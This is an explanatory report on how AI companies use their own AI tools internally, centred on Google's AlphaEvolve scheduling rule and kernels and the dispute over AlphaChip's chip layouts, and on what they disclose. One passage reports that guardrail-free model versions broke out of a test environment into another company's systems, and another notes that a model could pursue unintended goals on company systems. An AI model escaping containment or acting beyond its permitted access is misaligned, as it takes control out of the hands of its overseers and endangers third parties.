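# Frontier AI tools inside AI companies' own data centres and chip programmes: how they are deployed and what is disclosed

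## What internal deployment is, and why outsiders see little of it

On 14 May 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) write computer programs and automated tests score the results. According to the announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), one of those programs, a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, had already been in use for more than a year.

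Internal deployment is the operational use of an AI system inside the company that developed it. It differs from testing, in which staff try a system without relying on its output, and from external deployment, in which customers or the public get access. AI companies now use their own systems to write software, speed up the training of new models, design chips and run data centres. A quiet deployment is internal use that begins before a public announcement or continues without one; the term implies no wrongdoing. The disclosure lag is the time between the start of use and the first public account of it.

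### Two ways to define it

Most writers on the subject define internal deployment by who has access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. Stix and colleagues say they drew on the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The passage they quote from it refers to deployment for use by the system's developer, but does not include the word "exclusively".

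*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines internal deployment by the work a model does. A model is internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. The paper lists AI research, machine learning engineering, training data generation, model evaluation, safety research and the upkeep of core infrastructure. A model that performs these tasks counts whether or not customers can also use it. The paper calls models that only the developer can use "unreleased models".

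The definitions agree in simple cases. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) mentions "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data. It is exclusive to the company's engineers, and using it on AI software or core infrastructure is also privileged work.

AlphaEvolve is harder to classify. Both definitions covered it while only Google could use it, but Google Cloud, the company's cloud-computing business, has since marketed it to other firms. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported in July 2026 on its general availability and noted that Google had used it before it became a product. Google Cloud names the chemicals company BASF and the retailer Coolblue among AlphaEvolve's users. Once customers had access, AlphaEvolve was still an internal deployment under the task-based definition but not under the exclusive-use definition, even if Google's engineers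 kept using it for the same work.

Charnock and colleagues chose their wording to avoid that result. Outsiders want to know how much freedom a company gives a model on its own systems and what controls it has in place, and they cannot learn either from a public version of the model. Charnock and colleagues accept that unreleased models carry some risks of their own, because outsiders find it especially hard to judge what such a model can do and therefore how much damage a thief could cause with it.

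The task-based definition has a gap too. Kwon and Casper give an example of a high-stakes internal use in which a company keeps a model strictly in-house and uses it to study how people behave on its social network, so as to hold their attention longer. This fits their definition, but it does little to shape AI development, so on a plain reading it falls outside the task-based one. Charnock and colleagues reply that a model only its developer can use is very likely to be used for privileged work as well. That is plausible for a general model but much less so for a specialised one.

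The disagreement also depends on what counts as the same system. Kwon and Casper's first example of internal deployment is Claude Code, a coding tool that its developer, Anthropic, also sells. Anthropic's internal use is "exclusive" only if Claude Code connected to the company's private code is a different system from the one customers buy. One can argue that it is, since Stix and colleagues count prompts and databases as parts of a system along with the model. But then almost any product becomes "exclusive" once its maker connects it to private data, and the two definitions cover nearly the same systems.

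The broader sense of internal deployment is more useful for data centres and chips, because a company can keep using a tool on its own infrastructure long after the tool has gone on sale. The choice of definition matters to anyone drafting a disclosure rule. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment at all.

### A tool, a piece of code, a general model

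Both definitions cover the use of AlphaEvolve that produced Google's scheduling rule, but not the rule itself, which is not an AI system. Press reports easily miss this distinction. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described AlphaEvolve as "quietly at work inside Google for over a year", but Google DeepMind said it was the rule that had been in production for that long.

A company may deploy any of the following:

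- **A narrow tool**, an AI system that does one job and has to run each time the job comes up. Meta's TestGen-LLM, which Stix and colleagues cite as a system that Meta used only in-house, on Instagram and Facebook, is one.
- **Something an AI produced**, such as a piece of software or part of a chip design.
- **A general model** that staff use for whatever they are working on, from writing code to planning experiments.

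Code that an AI wrote keeps running after the AI has finished, even if the AI is later switched off. The white paper *AlphaEvolve*, which Google DeepMind published with the announcement, prints the scheduling rule, a function of a few lines. The rule runs without a language model. Engineers can read, test and remove it, and its behaviour does not change when someone updates the model that wrote it.

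Such contributions turn up in a few parts of an AI company's infrastructure. One is the scheduler, the software that decides which machine in a data centre takes each incoming job. Google's is called Borg. Every job needs some processor capacity and some memory, so if a machine runs out of memory while half its processor capacity is free, no further job fits on it and the free half goes to waste. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* calls this "resource stranding" and treats the task of placing jobs as a form of bin packing, the problem of fitting objects of different sizes into as few boxes as possible. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best packing, so schedulers use heuristics, which are simple rules, such as AlphaEvolve's, that give good decisions quickly. A narrow tool can also help. Google Research describes models that predict how long a virtual machine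 (a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer) will stay in use.

Companies also use AI tools to improve kernels, the small, heavily optimised programs that each carry out one basic operation on an AI chip, such as multiplying two matrices (large grids of numbers). Training a model repeats these operations so often that a faster kernel can shorten the whole training run. Much of the engineering involves dividing a large multiplication into tiles, pieces sized to keep the chip calculating instead of waiting for data. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the chip, so specialists could spend months finding it.

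Google trains and runs its AI models on its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a hardware description language such as Verilog and revise the code for months to save space and power. The finished design then goes to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. Any AI suggestion still in the design at that point becomes part of the hardware and cannot be corrected with a software update.

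A general model is different because the AI itself is in use every day, and its tasks are not fixed in advance. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, but this does not show how much staff relied on it. There is better evidence of actual use for Claude Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it used the model widely in-house late in the model's development.

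The categories can overlap within one project. AlphaEvolve is a specialised system, but it uses two of Google's general models, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, to generate ideas, and its output is ordinary code. A statement that "AI runs the data centre" could refer to the specialised system, the general models or the code, and each meaning would need different evidence.

### Why a released product leaves more evidence

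Once a product is on sale, its maker no longer controls what people learn about it. Users post its failures, researchers run their own tests, journalists write about it and competitors study it. A regulator can find out that it exists and roughly what it can do, even if the company publishes very little. Kwon and Casper argue that a system used only internally produces none of this evidence, so outsiders know only what the company decides to tell them. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and with new drugs, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

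Visibility is one of six points on which they compare the two kinds of deployment:

| | External deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, usage limits | Fewer safeguards; sometimes a version that complies with any request |
| Access | Metered and logged, through a fixed interface | Staff can change the system's instructions and its connections to other tools |
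| Applications | Customer services, with little access to sensitive company data | AI research, analysis of user data, company strategy |
| Visibility | User reports, research, press, competitors | Whatever the company discloses |
| Boundaries | A distinct product with fairly stable versions | Continuous changes and links to other AI systems |
| Accountability | Public criticism can bring corrections | No outside pressure, although internal choices shape later products |

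The entries on configuration and access matter most for general models. Before releasing a model, developers normally train it to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers inside the company may use a "helpful-only" version without that training. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers or alter its live systems, while an internal research system may have permission to read the company's private code, write to experimental code and start training runs. It may also call on other AI systems, with little human supervision of what passes between them.

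In 2025 Stix and colleagues called their own account of internal safeguards speculative and said there was no public evidence about which company resources internal systems could reach. They gave two reasons to expect weaker safeguards internally: restrictions often make a model less capable, and a company's reputation is less at risk when the users are its own staff. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, from July 2026, provides firmer evidence. It describes OpenAI's disclosure that versions of its models without guardrails had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. That happened during a capability test, not in day-to-day use, but it leaves little doubt that AI companies run models internally without the public safeguards.

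Outsiders don't see an ordinary manufacturer's prototypes either, and few people mind. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* why AI may need different treatment. Crash tests on a new car make sense shortly before sale because the car mainly endangers the people who will ride in it. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before release. A thief could copy it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue an unintended goal while working on the company's own systems.

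This argument applies to capable general models but has very little force for a scheduling rule a few lines long. Stix and colleagues leave small, specialised systems out of their report for much the same reason, since most are unlikely to do severe harm. Still, when companies don't disclose such systems, the public doesn't learn how much AI already contributes to the infrastructure on which companies build more AI.

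Developers usually document a model publicly in a system card, which reports its tests, risks and safeguards. They generally publish the card when they release the model, which limits what outsiders learn about internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that in-house work with no direct link to the model being released may go unreported. A scheduling rule or a chip circuit gets no card of its own because it is not a model.

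Outsiders do sometimes learn about internal models through accidental leaks or from staff, so "no signals" is a little too strong. The public first heard of Claude Mythos in March 2026 because a wrong setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Mills's Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), drew on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's summary of her article, *'Stop training new models'*, adds that the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. It also includes Anthropic's reply that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

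Companies can also give outside reviewers access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, and could have such information removed from the published text. This access is useful, but it depends on the company's consent. Leaks and disclosures by worried employees do not require that consent, but they tend to reveal dramatic cases and are unlikely to cover routine improvements, such as a better way of packing jobs onto servers.

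### What to ask about each case

Any reported internal use therefore raises the questions of what the company deployed, when it began using it, who made the use public, and how long afterwards. The company may have deployed a narrow tool, something an AI had produced, or a general model. Companies often give a rough period instead of a date, and the start of testing is easily confused with the start of real use. A company that discloses the use itself can choose when to do so and which facts to include, but it can't when the information comes out through a leak or an accident.

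Outsiders can often check little of what a company reports, even when it has been fairly open. Anyone can read the scheduling rule in the *AlphaEvolve* white paper and judge its logic, but Google measured and published the amount of computing capacity the rule saves with no independent check. To repeat the measurement, a researcher would need Google's machines and workload.

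## AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve improves programs by trial and error, building each new round from the versions that scored best. Genetic programming has worked this way for decades, but programmers had to write the rules for altering the code by hand. AlphaEvolve uses language models to alter the code instead.

Google DeepMind had already tried the idea in FunSearch, which it presented in 2023. FunSearch could change only one function of at most about 20 lines, and it needed millions of suggestions from its models. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of suggestions. AlphaEvolve also gets better results from stronger models, which FunSearch did not.

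### How AlphaEvolve produces a program

A run goes through these steps:

1. An engineer writes a scorer, which is code that tests a candidate program and returns one or more numbers. Higher numbers are better. The engineer also supplies a working program to start from, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and can add background material such as research papers.
2. AlphaEvolve puts together a prompt from earlier programs, their scores and instructions for proposing changes.
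3. Gemini models reply with edits, each consisting of a passage of existing code and its replacement. The faster model, Gemini Flash, supplies a large number of ideas, and the more capable Gemini Pro supplies occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the scorer. Candidates face small, cheap tests first, and only those that do well go on to harder ones.
5. The new program and its scores go into a database, from which AlphaEvolve draws the examples for the next prompt.

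Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* that, in the last step, new code becomes the parent of the next generation if it performs better. This simplifies the full procedure, in which the database also keeps programs that differ from the best one so far. If AlphaEvolve kept only the best program, the candidates would soon all look alike and the search could get stuck.

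Google DeepMind considers it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, to score a single candidate. The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026).

Google DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve with parts of the system removed. Results got worse when the company switched off the evolutionary loop, so that the models received the same starting program every time, and when it left the background material out of the prompts. These tests used two mathematical problems, and Google DeepMind published no equivalent tests for its data centres.

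The search is automatic, but people have to define what counts as a good result, which can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of mathematicians and other specialists who used AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months adjusting their experiments and uncovering constraints they had not stated, to steer the system towards valid solutions. The data-centre rule also took a good deal of human work. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper thanks eighteen people for their part in it, including five who led the project jointly and some who only advised or reviewed.

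### The scheduling rule

Borg must place jobs as they arrive, without knowing which jobs will come next. Google DeepMind treats this as a bin-packing problem with two dimensions, processor capacity and memory. Borg first finds the machines with room for the job. The rule then scores each one, and Borg sends the job to the highest-scoring machine, subject to other objectives that Google has not described.

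The rule from the white paper, written as a formula, is:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Because of the minus sign, the machine with the smallest sum in the brackets is best.

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and two machines have room for it. The numbers are invented.

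| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 8 cores, 32 GB | 16 cores, 20 GB |
| c | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| m | 16/32 = 0.5 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
| m/c + c/m | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3.2 + 0.31 = 3.51 |
| Score | −3.00 | −4.56 |
| Free after the job | 4 cores, 16 GB | 12 cores, 4 GB |

Machine A is the better choice because a second identical job would fit on it exactly. On machine B, the first job would leave 12 cores sharing only 4 GB of memory, and most of those cores would probably go unused.

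The rule's choice of machine depends mostly on the two ratios. Their sum is 2 when the job would use equal shares of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory, and it rises as the shares move apart. The rule therefore favours machines whose free processor capacity and memory are in the same proportion as the job's requirements.

Among machines with equally suitable proportions, the other two terms favour the emptiest. A third machine with 32 free cores and 128 GB would score −2.25 and beat machine A, because the job would use only an eighth of each resource. Best Fit, a well-known alternative, instead picks the machine with the least space left over, which concentrates jobs on fewer machines. It came close to the top in *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026), a comparison of packing rules on real data. Google DeepMind does not explain why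 spreading jobs out works better for its fleet, and Borg's other objectives may partly offset this spreading.

### How Google tested it

The search started from the rule that Borg was already using. A simulator of Google's data centres scored each candidate rule using past records of jobs and machine capacity. A rule can do well on old records just because it fits their peculiarities, so Google also tested the winning rule on recent records that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule there too, and Google rolled it out to the entire fleet.

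According to Google DeepMind, measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers otherwise wasted capacity equal to 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

This is a sensible sequence of tests, and a measurement on live machines is much better evidence than a simulation alone. But a fleet-wide rollout makes the gain harder to measure, because no machines still run the old rule for comparison. Google has not said whether it compared the results with an earlier period, simulated the old rule or kept the old rule on some machines for a while.

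Google DeepMind preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have learned to choose the machines. It says AlphaEvolve's code performed better, though it gives no figures for the comparison. The code was also easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer who wants to know why a job went to machine A can work out the scores by hand, as above, which is impossible with a large neural network. A poor rule would waste capacity but could not put a job where it doesn't fit, because Borg has already excluded machines without enough room.

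### Faster kernels

Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement covered a change to a circuit in a forthcoming TPU and two kernels. One of the kernels multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. Engineers had chosen its tile size either with a program that tried many sizes, and had to repeat the search whenever the matrices changed shape, or with a rule they wrote themselves. AlphaEvolve wrote the rule instead.

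AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for dividing up the matrix multiplication in a kernel used to train Gemini. The rule decides only how the work is divided, so it cannot change the answer. Google collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for testing. AlphaEvolve timed each candidate rule on real TPUs. Compared with the rule that experts had written, the new one made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

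The two percentages are compatible. Alexander Novikov, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told VentureBeat that the kernel's running time had improved by 23%. If the kernel now takes 23% less time, a 1% saving overall implies that it previously took a little over 4% of training time. If it does 23% more work in the same time, the share is a little over 5%. Google has not published the actual share, so this does not show that the percentages are correct.

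Google DeepMind's accounts differ on how much engineering time the new method saves. In the white paper, it compares days of automated experiments with several months of engineering work, but in the announcement it wrote that the work had previously taken weeks. Neither account gives hours or staff numbers.

AlphaEvolve, which is built on Gemini, sped up Gemini's training with this kernel. Google DeepMind calls such gains moderate and says the feedback from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next takes months.

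The other kernel, FlashAttention, computes attention, the central calculation in most language models. Here AlphaEvolve edited code that had already been produced and optimised by a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip. Engineers rarely change such code directly. For one model running on graphics processors (GPUs), the kernel became 32% faster ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement), and the steps that prepare its input and process its output became 15% faster. Google DeepMind compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input.

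Google DeepMind says the Gemini rule is in production but does not say whether the FlashAttention code is. It describes building such improvements into compilers as a possibility. The 32% figure is therefore evidence of what AlphaEvolve can do, but not of a saving in Google's data centres.

### The results of May 2026

On 7 May 2026, a year after the announcement, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a core component of Google's infrastructure and reported several new results.

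Spanner, a large database system that Google built, stores new data in batches and later merges them, which means rewriting data already in storage. AlphaEvolve changed the rules for merging and reduced write amplification, the ratio of data written to data in the original request, by 20%. A database that used to write 10 GB for every gigabyte it received would now write 8 GB.

AlphaEvolve also provided ideas for new compiler techniques, which reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. Google DeepMind credits the system with "insights", so people may have done much of the work of turning them into usable techniques.

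The update also mentions better cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory, and the policy determines what to remove when it fills up. AlphaEvolve found the new policies in two days, work that had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind does not say how much better they are or whether Google uses them.

These results are harder to assess than the scheduling rule. Google DeepMind published no code for them in the update and gave no start dates. It also did not say whether the 20% reduction applies to all of Spanner or only to some databases.

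### When use began and what Google has left out

Google disclosed the scheduling rule on 14 May 2025, after it had been in production for over a year. Google has not given a start date, so the delay could be considerably longer.

The same announcement says Google had deployed AlphaEvolve's algorithms across its computing systems "over the past year", so the lag for the Gemini kernel was probably a year or less. Nobody outside Google can work out the lag for the May 2026 results.

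According to the white paper, an "early version" of AlphaEvolve produced the scheduling rule. The paper lists Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro as the models in the later system that Google DeepMind announced, but does not identify the models that wrote the rule.

Although Google published the rule's code, important information is still missing:

- The size of the fleet, without which nobody can convert 0.7% into a number of machines.
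- The unit of measurement. The rule takes account of processors and memory, but Google has not explained how it combined them into one percentage or whether AI chips count.
- The baseline. Google has not published the rule that AlphaEvolve's replaced. Other parts of the scheduler change as well: Google Research has deployed an algorithm on Borg that also takes account of how long virtual machines are likely to run.
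- The range of error, and how far the gain varies between data centres or over time. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria repeated the 0.7% average in December 2025 without adding either.
- The number of failed attempts. For mathematics, Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 problems and improved on it in about 20%. It gives no such count for infrastructure.
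- The rollout procedure, including how quickly the rule spread through the fleet, who approved it and how Google would have reversed it.

The most important missing figure for judging AlphaEvolve as a tool is the number of failed attempts. Four successes in five attempts would be remarkable, but four in several hundred would suggest that using it usually wastes engineers' time.

### Why dollar estimates are guesses

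Google has not put a dollar value on the 0.7%. A rough estimate can start from the capital spending of its parent company, Alphabet. PYMNTS's *Pichai* gives this as $52.5 billion for 2024 and a projected $85 billion for 2025, and reports that two-thirds of spending in the second quarter of 2025 went to servers. If that proportion held for both years, Alphabet spent $35 billion on servers in 2024 and planned to spend about $56.7 billion in 2025.

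If 0.7% more usable capacity saves 0.7% of a year's spending on servers, the saving is $245 million at the 2024 rate or $397 million at the 2025 rate. The estimate also depends on how much of the spending goes on machines that benefit from the rule, and on what Google does with the capacity it recovers. The second and third rows below are invented.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
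| Yearly spending on servers | $35 billion | $56.7 billion |
| Share spent on machines that benefit | 25% | 100% |
| Value of recovered capacity, relative to its cost | 1 | 3 |
| Yearly value of 0.7% | $61 million | $1.19 billion |

The high estimate is about nineteen times the low one, and Google has published nothing that rules out either. The starting assumption is also weak, because a fast-growing company does not buy servers at a steady rate.

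Published estimates have the same problem. Live in the Future's *Google's Algorithm-Writing AI Improved the Model That Powers It. Nobody Noticed* estimates the benefit at $500 million a year. It also values the electricity saved at about $10.5 million a year and the hardware Google no longer needs to buy at up to $1.4 billion. The $500 million figure depends on how much revenue Google could earn from the recovered capacity, which the article assumes without showing a calculation. Google's spending may not have fallen, since the company describes the benefit as completing more tasks on the same machines.

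Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, did not mention AlphaEvolve in *Q2 earnings call*, the text of his remarks to investors on the second quarter of 2025, although this was the first earnings call after Google announced the system. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, did not name it either, less than two weeks after Google Cloud made it available to all customers. He did say that internal use of Antigravity, Google's platform for AI coding agents, had put a team working on the Chrome browser on track to do two years' work in three months.

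Both texts contain only Pichai's prepared remarks. Alphabet may have discussed AlphaEvolve in answers to analysts, on other calls or in its annual reports. The omission could also reflect the small sum involved, since even the high estimate in the table is only about 1.4% of the capital spending that Alphabet projected for 2025.

### What outsiders have been able to reproduce

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are the easiest to check. Google DeepMind published a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method of its kind. Anyone can verify it by working through the algebra. Another result is an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11-dimensional space without overlapping. A short program can check the distances between them, and neither check requires access to AlphaEvolve or trust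 in Google.

Other researchers have rebuilt the method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another system, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems. It outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine when all three had the same computing budget.

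The comparison with AlphaEvolve is weaker because it uses Google's published scores rather than new runs under the same conditions. It still shows that the general method works outside Google. The *CodeEvolve* experiments also produced strong results for their cost with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Researchers have also tried similar methods on computing infrastructure. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) includes case studies on scheduling database transactions and on cutting the cost of discounted cloud machines that a provider can take back at short notice. These problems are closer to Google's scheduling problem than pure mathematics is, but they involve different systems and workloads.

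Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected Google Cloud customers from December 2025 and to all of them from 9 July 2026. Customers write the scorer and can run it on any machine, so they can measure the gain on their own software without relying on Google's figures. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report, for example, that Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. Customers supplied many such claims, but Google selected and published them to promote the product.

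None of this confirms the figures from Google's own data centres. Running the scheduling rule on another company's jobs would not confirm them either, because a rule's performance may depend on the workload. Earlier studies with artificial data had found that a rule called Most Recently Used packed jobs best. In *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement*, which used real data on virtual machines, the simpler First Fit rule did better, possibly because real jobs differ in size and duration from the artificial ones. AlphaEvolve's rule is tailored to Google's workload, so results elsewhere would neither confirm nor disprove the 0.7% saving at Google. The same problem applies to the figures for the Gemini kernel and Spanner.

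## AI-designed layouts and circuits in Google's TPU chips

Google used AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for more than a year before announcing it. The company was more open about AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges a chip's components. Google's researchers described the method in April 2020, four months before the first TPU that used it went to the manufacturer. Outsiders still disagree about whether AlphaChip works better than older tools.

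### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

Engineers divide a chip into blocks, such as memory controllers and network interfaces, and lay out each block separately. A block contains macros, which are large ready-made components such as memory arrays, and far more standard cells, which are tiny logic circuits. One open design that researchers have used to test AlphaChip has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells.

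Floorplanning, or macro placement, means deciding where the macros go on the chip. Long wires slow a chip down and use more power, but if the components are too close together, there is no room for the wires between them. No known fast method always finds the best arrangement, which is also true of packing jobs onto machines.

Exact wire lengths only become clear late in the design, so software estimates them. It draws the smallest rectangle around the points that a wire must connect, then adds the rectangle's width and height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (5, 1), the rectangle is 5 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 9.

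AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward and gradually learns which actions lead to higher rewards. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, presented it in the journal *Nature*. It works like this:

1. Software groups the standard cells into clusters and divides the block's area into a grid.
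2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell.
3. When all the macros are in place, a simpler algorithm positions the clusters as though springs connected them.
4. The system scores the finished layout on estimated wire length, density (how tightly the components are packed) and congestion (how many wires compete for the same space). Lower scores are better.
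5. The network receives the negative of this score as its reward, adjusts itself and starts again.

The score is a weighted sum, usually the wire length plus half the density and half the congestion. Google's published result for Ariane, a small open-source processor, is 0.098 + 0.5 × 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.868, or about 0.79. Engineers call this the proxy cost because it stands in for the speed, power use and size of the finished chip. Measuring those takes hours with commercial software, which is too slow for a network that needs thousands of attempts.

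Clusters and grids save time too. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that such shortcuts do not make the feedback much less accurate.

According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip is first trained on blocks from earlier TPUs, such as memory controllers and data buffers, before it works on a new block. This stage is called pre-training. AlphaChip's network represents a block as a web of connected components, so what it learns on one block can help with the next, whereas older placement tools start afresh each time.

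Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that AlphaChip could, in under six hours, produce a layout at least as good as a human one in power use, performance and area. That time excluded pre-training, which took 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks.

### From preprint to production

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, November 2024) includes a timeline of AlphaChip's use. All three authors had worked on the original paper.

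| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | Preprint describing the method |
| August 2020 | Tape-out of TPU v5e, with 10 AlphaChip layouts |
| June 2021 | *Nature* paper |
| September 2021 | Tape-out of TPU v5p, with 15 layouts |
| January to July 2022 | Google releases the code |
| October 2022 | Tape-out of Trillium, the sixth TPU generation, with 25 layouts |
| March 2024 | Axion, Google's general-purpose data-centre processor, adopts 7 layouts |
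| September 2024 | *Nature* publishes an addendum; the chip company MediaTek announces that it has extended the method for its own chips |

Each layout covers one block. Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip's share of the blocks grew with each TPU generation, but they do not say how many blocks any of the chips has, so ten layouts could be a large or small part of a TPU.

The timeline is also incomplete. In a footnote, Goldie and colleagues write that AlphaChip "has been deployed in other hardware across Alphabet that we cannot yet disclose". Companies seldom acknowledge undisclosed deployments, and the researchers mentioned this one only because they were defending their work against critics. They did not say what the hardware was or why they could not name it, though a forthcoming product would be an ordinary reason for secrecy.

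### The first challenges

In the *Nature* paper, AlphaChip did better on five TPU blocks than human designers, RePlAce (a placement program from the University of California, San Diego) and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, starts with any layout and makes random changes. It keeps changes that improve the layout and some that make it worse, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one, but accepts fewer of the worse changes as the run goes on.

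A second team at Google thought this comparison had unfairly favoured AlphaChip. In an unpublished paper known as *Stronger Baselines*, it compared AlphaChip with annealing on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits. The original version of annealing could only swap macros, flip them or shift them locally. The second team also let it move macros over long distances and shuffle several at once. *The False Dawn*, a critique by the chip-design researcher Igor Markov (2023), reports that annealing then produced better layouts than AlphaChip in less time.

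Google declined to publish the paper. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found the experiments did not support the paper's conclusions, and that they could not reproduce its figures for AlphaChip. They also say that Markov co-wrote the paper but did not disclose this when he cited it as independent evidence, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The dispute led to a dismissal, a lawsuit and allegations of fraud. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the employee who suspected fraud had said he had no evidence of it.

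Researchers in San Diego then carried out the first large test outside the company. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used the code that Google had released and rebuilt parts that it had not. They tested it on three open designs, with no pre-training. Markov's summary gives these running times in hours:

| Design | Google's code | Simulated annealing | Cadence's commercial tool |
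|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 32.31 | 12.50 | 0.05 |
| BlackParrot | 50.51 | 12.50 | 0.33 |
| MemPool Group | 81.23 | 12.50 | 1.27 |

The Cadence tool also produced the best layouts overall, followed by annealing and then Google's code. An IBM designer working by hand did better than Google's code too.

Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, used the San Diego results to compare wire lengths on 18 chip designs. He told Communications of the ACM, for its article *Updates Spark Uproar*, that Google's method needed 35% more wire on average than RePlAce, while annealing needed 17% more than RePlAce. The magazine asked Google for results on public test designs but did not receive any.

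None of these outside tests used the TPU blocks from the *Nature* paper, because Google has not released them. Markov argues that this rules out a full reproduction. Google says another of its own teams reproduced the results before the code came out, but that team had access to data that outsiders lack. The comparison with human designers is also hard to judge. According to Google's notes on the code, the designers had used commercial placement software, so AlphaChip was compared with people and software together, and nobody outside Google knows how much effort the designers put in.

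### Google's reply and *Nature*'s review

Goldie and colleagues object that the San Diego team never tested AlphaChip as originally described. In their view, the team removed the method's main advantage by leaving out pre-training. They compare this to judging AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by a version that had not been trained on any games of Go. On Ariane, a network without pre-training had needed 48 hours to come close to the result a pre-trained one could reach in six.

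They also make several narrower complaints:

- The team used 26 programs to collect experience for the network, where Google had used 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16.
- It stopped training too early on the four designs for which it published training curves.
- Its designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes. Google's TPU blocks used processes below seven nanometres, where wires can run out of room at lower densities.
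- It could not or would not share some of the files needed to repeat its main results.

The complaint about pre-training was serious, but Google had contributed to the problem by stating in its instructions for Ariane that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper. The point about graphics processors is weaker. As evidence that more of them help, Goldie and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which eight, the largest number tried, gave the best result, but the San Diego team had also used eight.

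Goldie and colleagues also describe an unpublished test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts without knowing who or what had produced them, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. Its layouts also came first more often than those by human experts. This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favour, because the engineers judged real TPU blocks on the measures that mattered to them. But Google has released neither the layouts nor the scores, and it says its software licences forbid publishing comparisons with the commercial tools.

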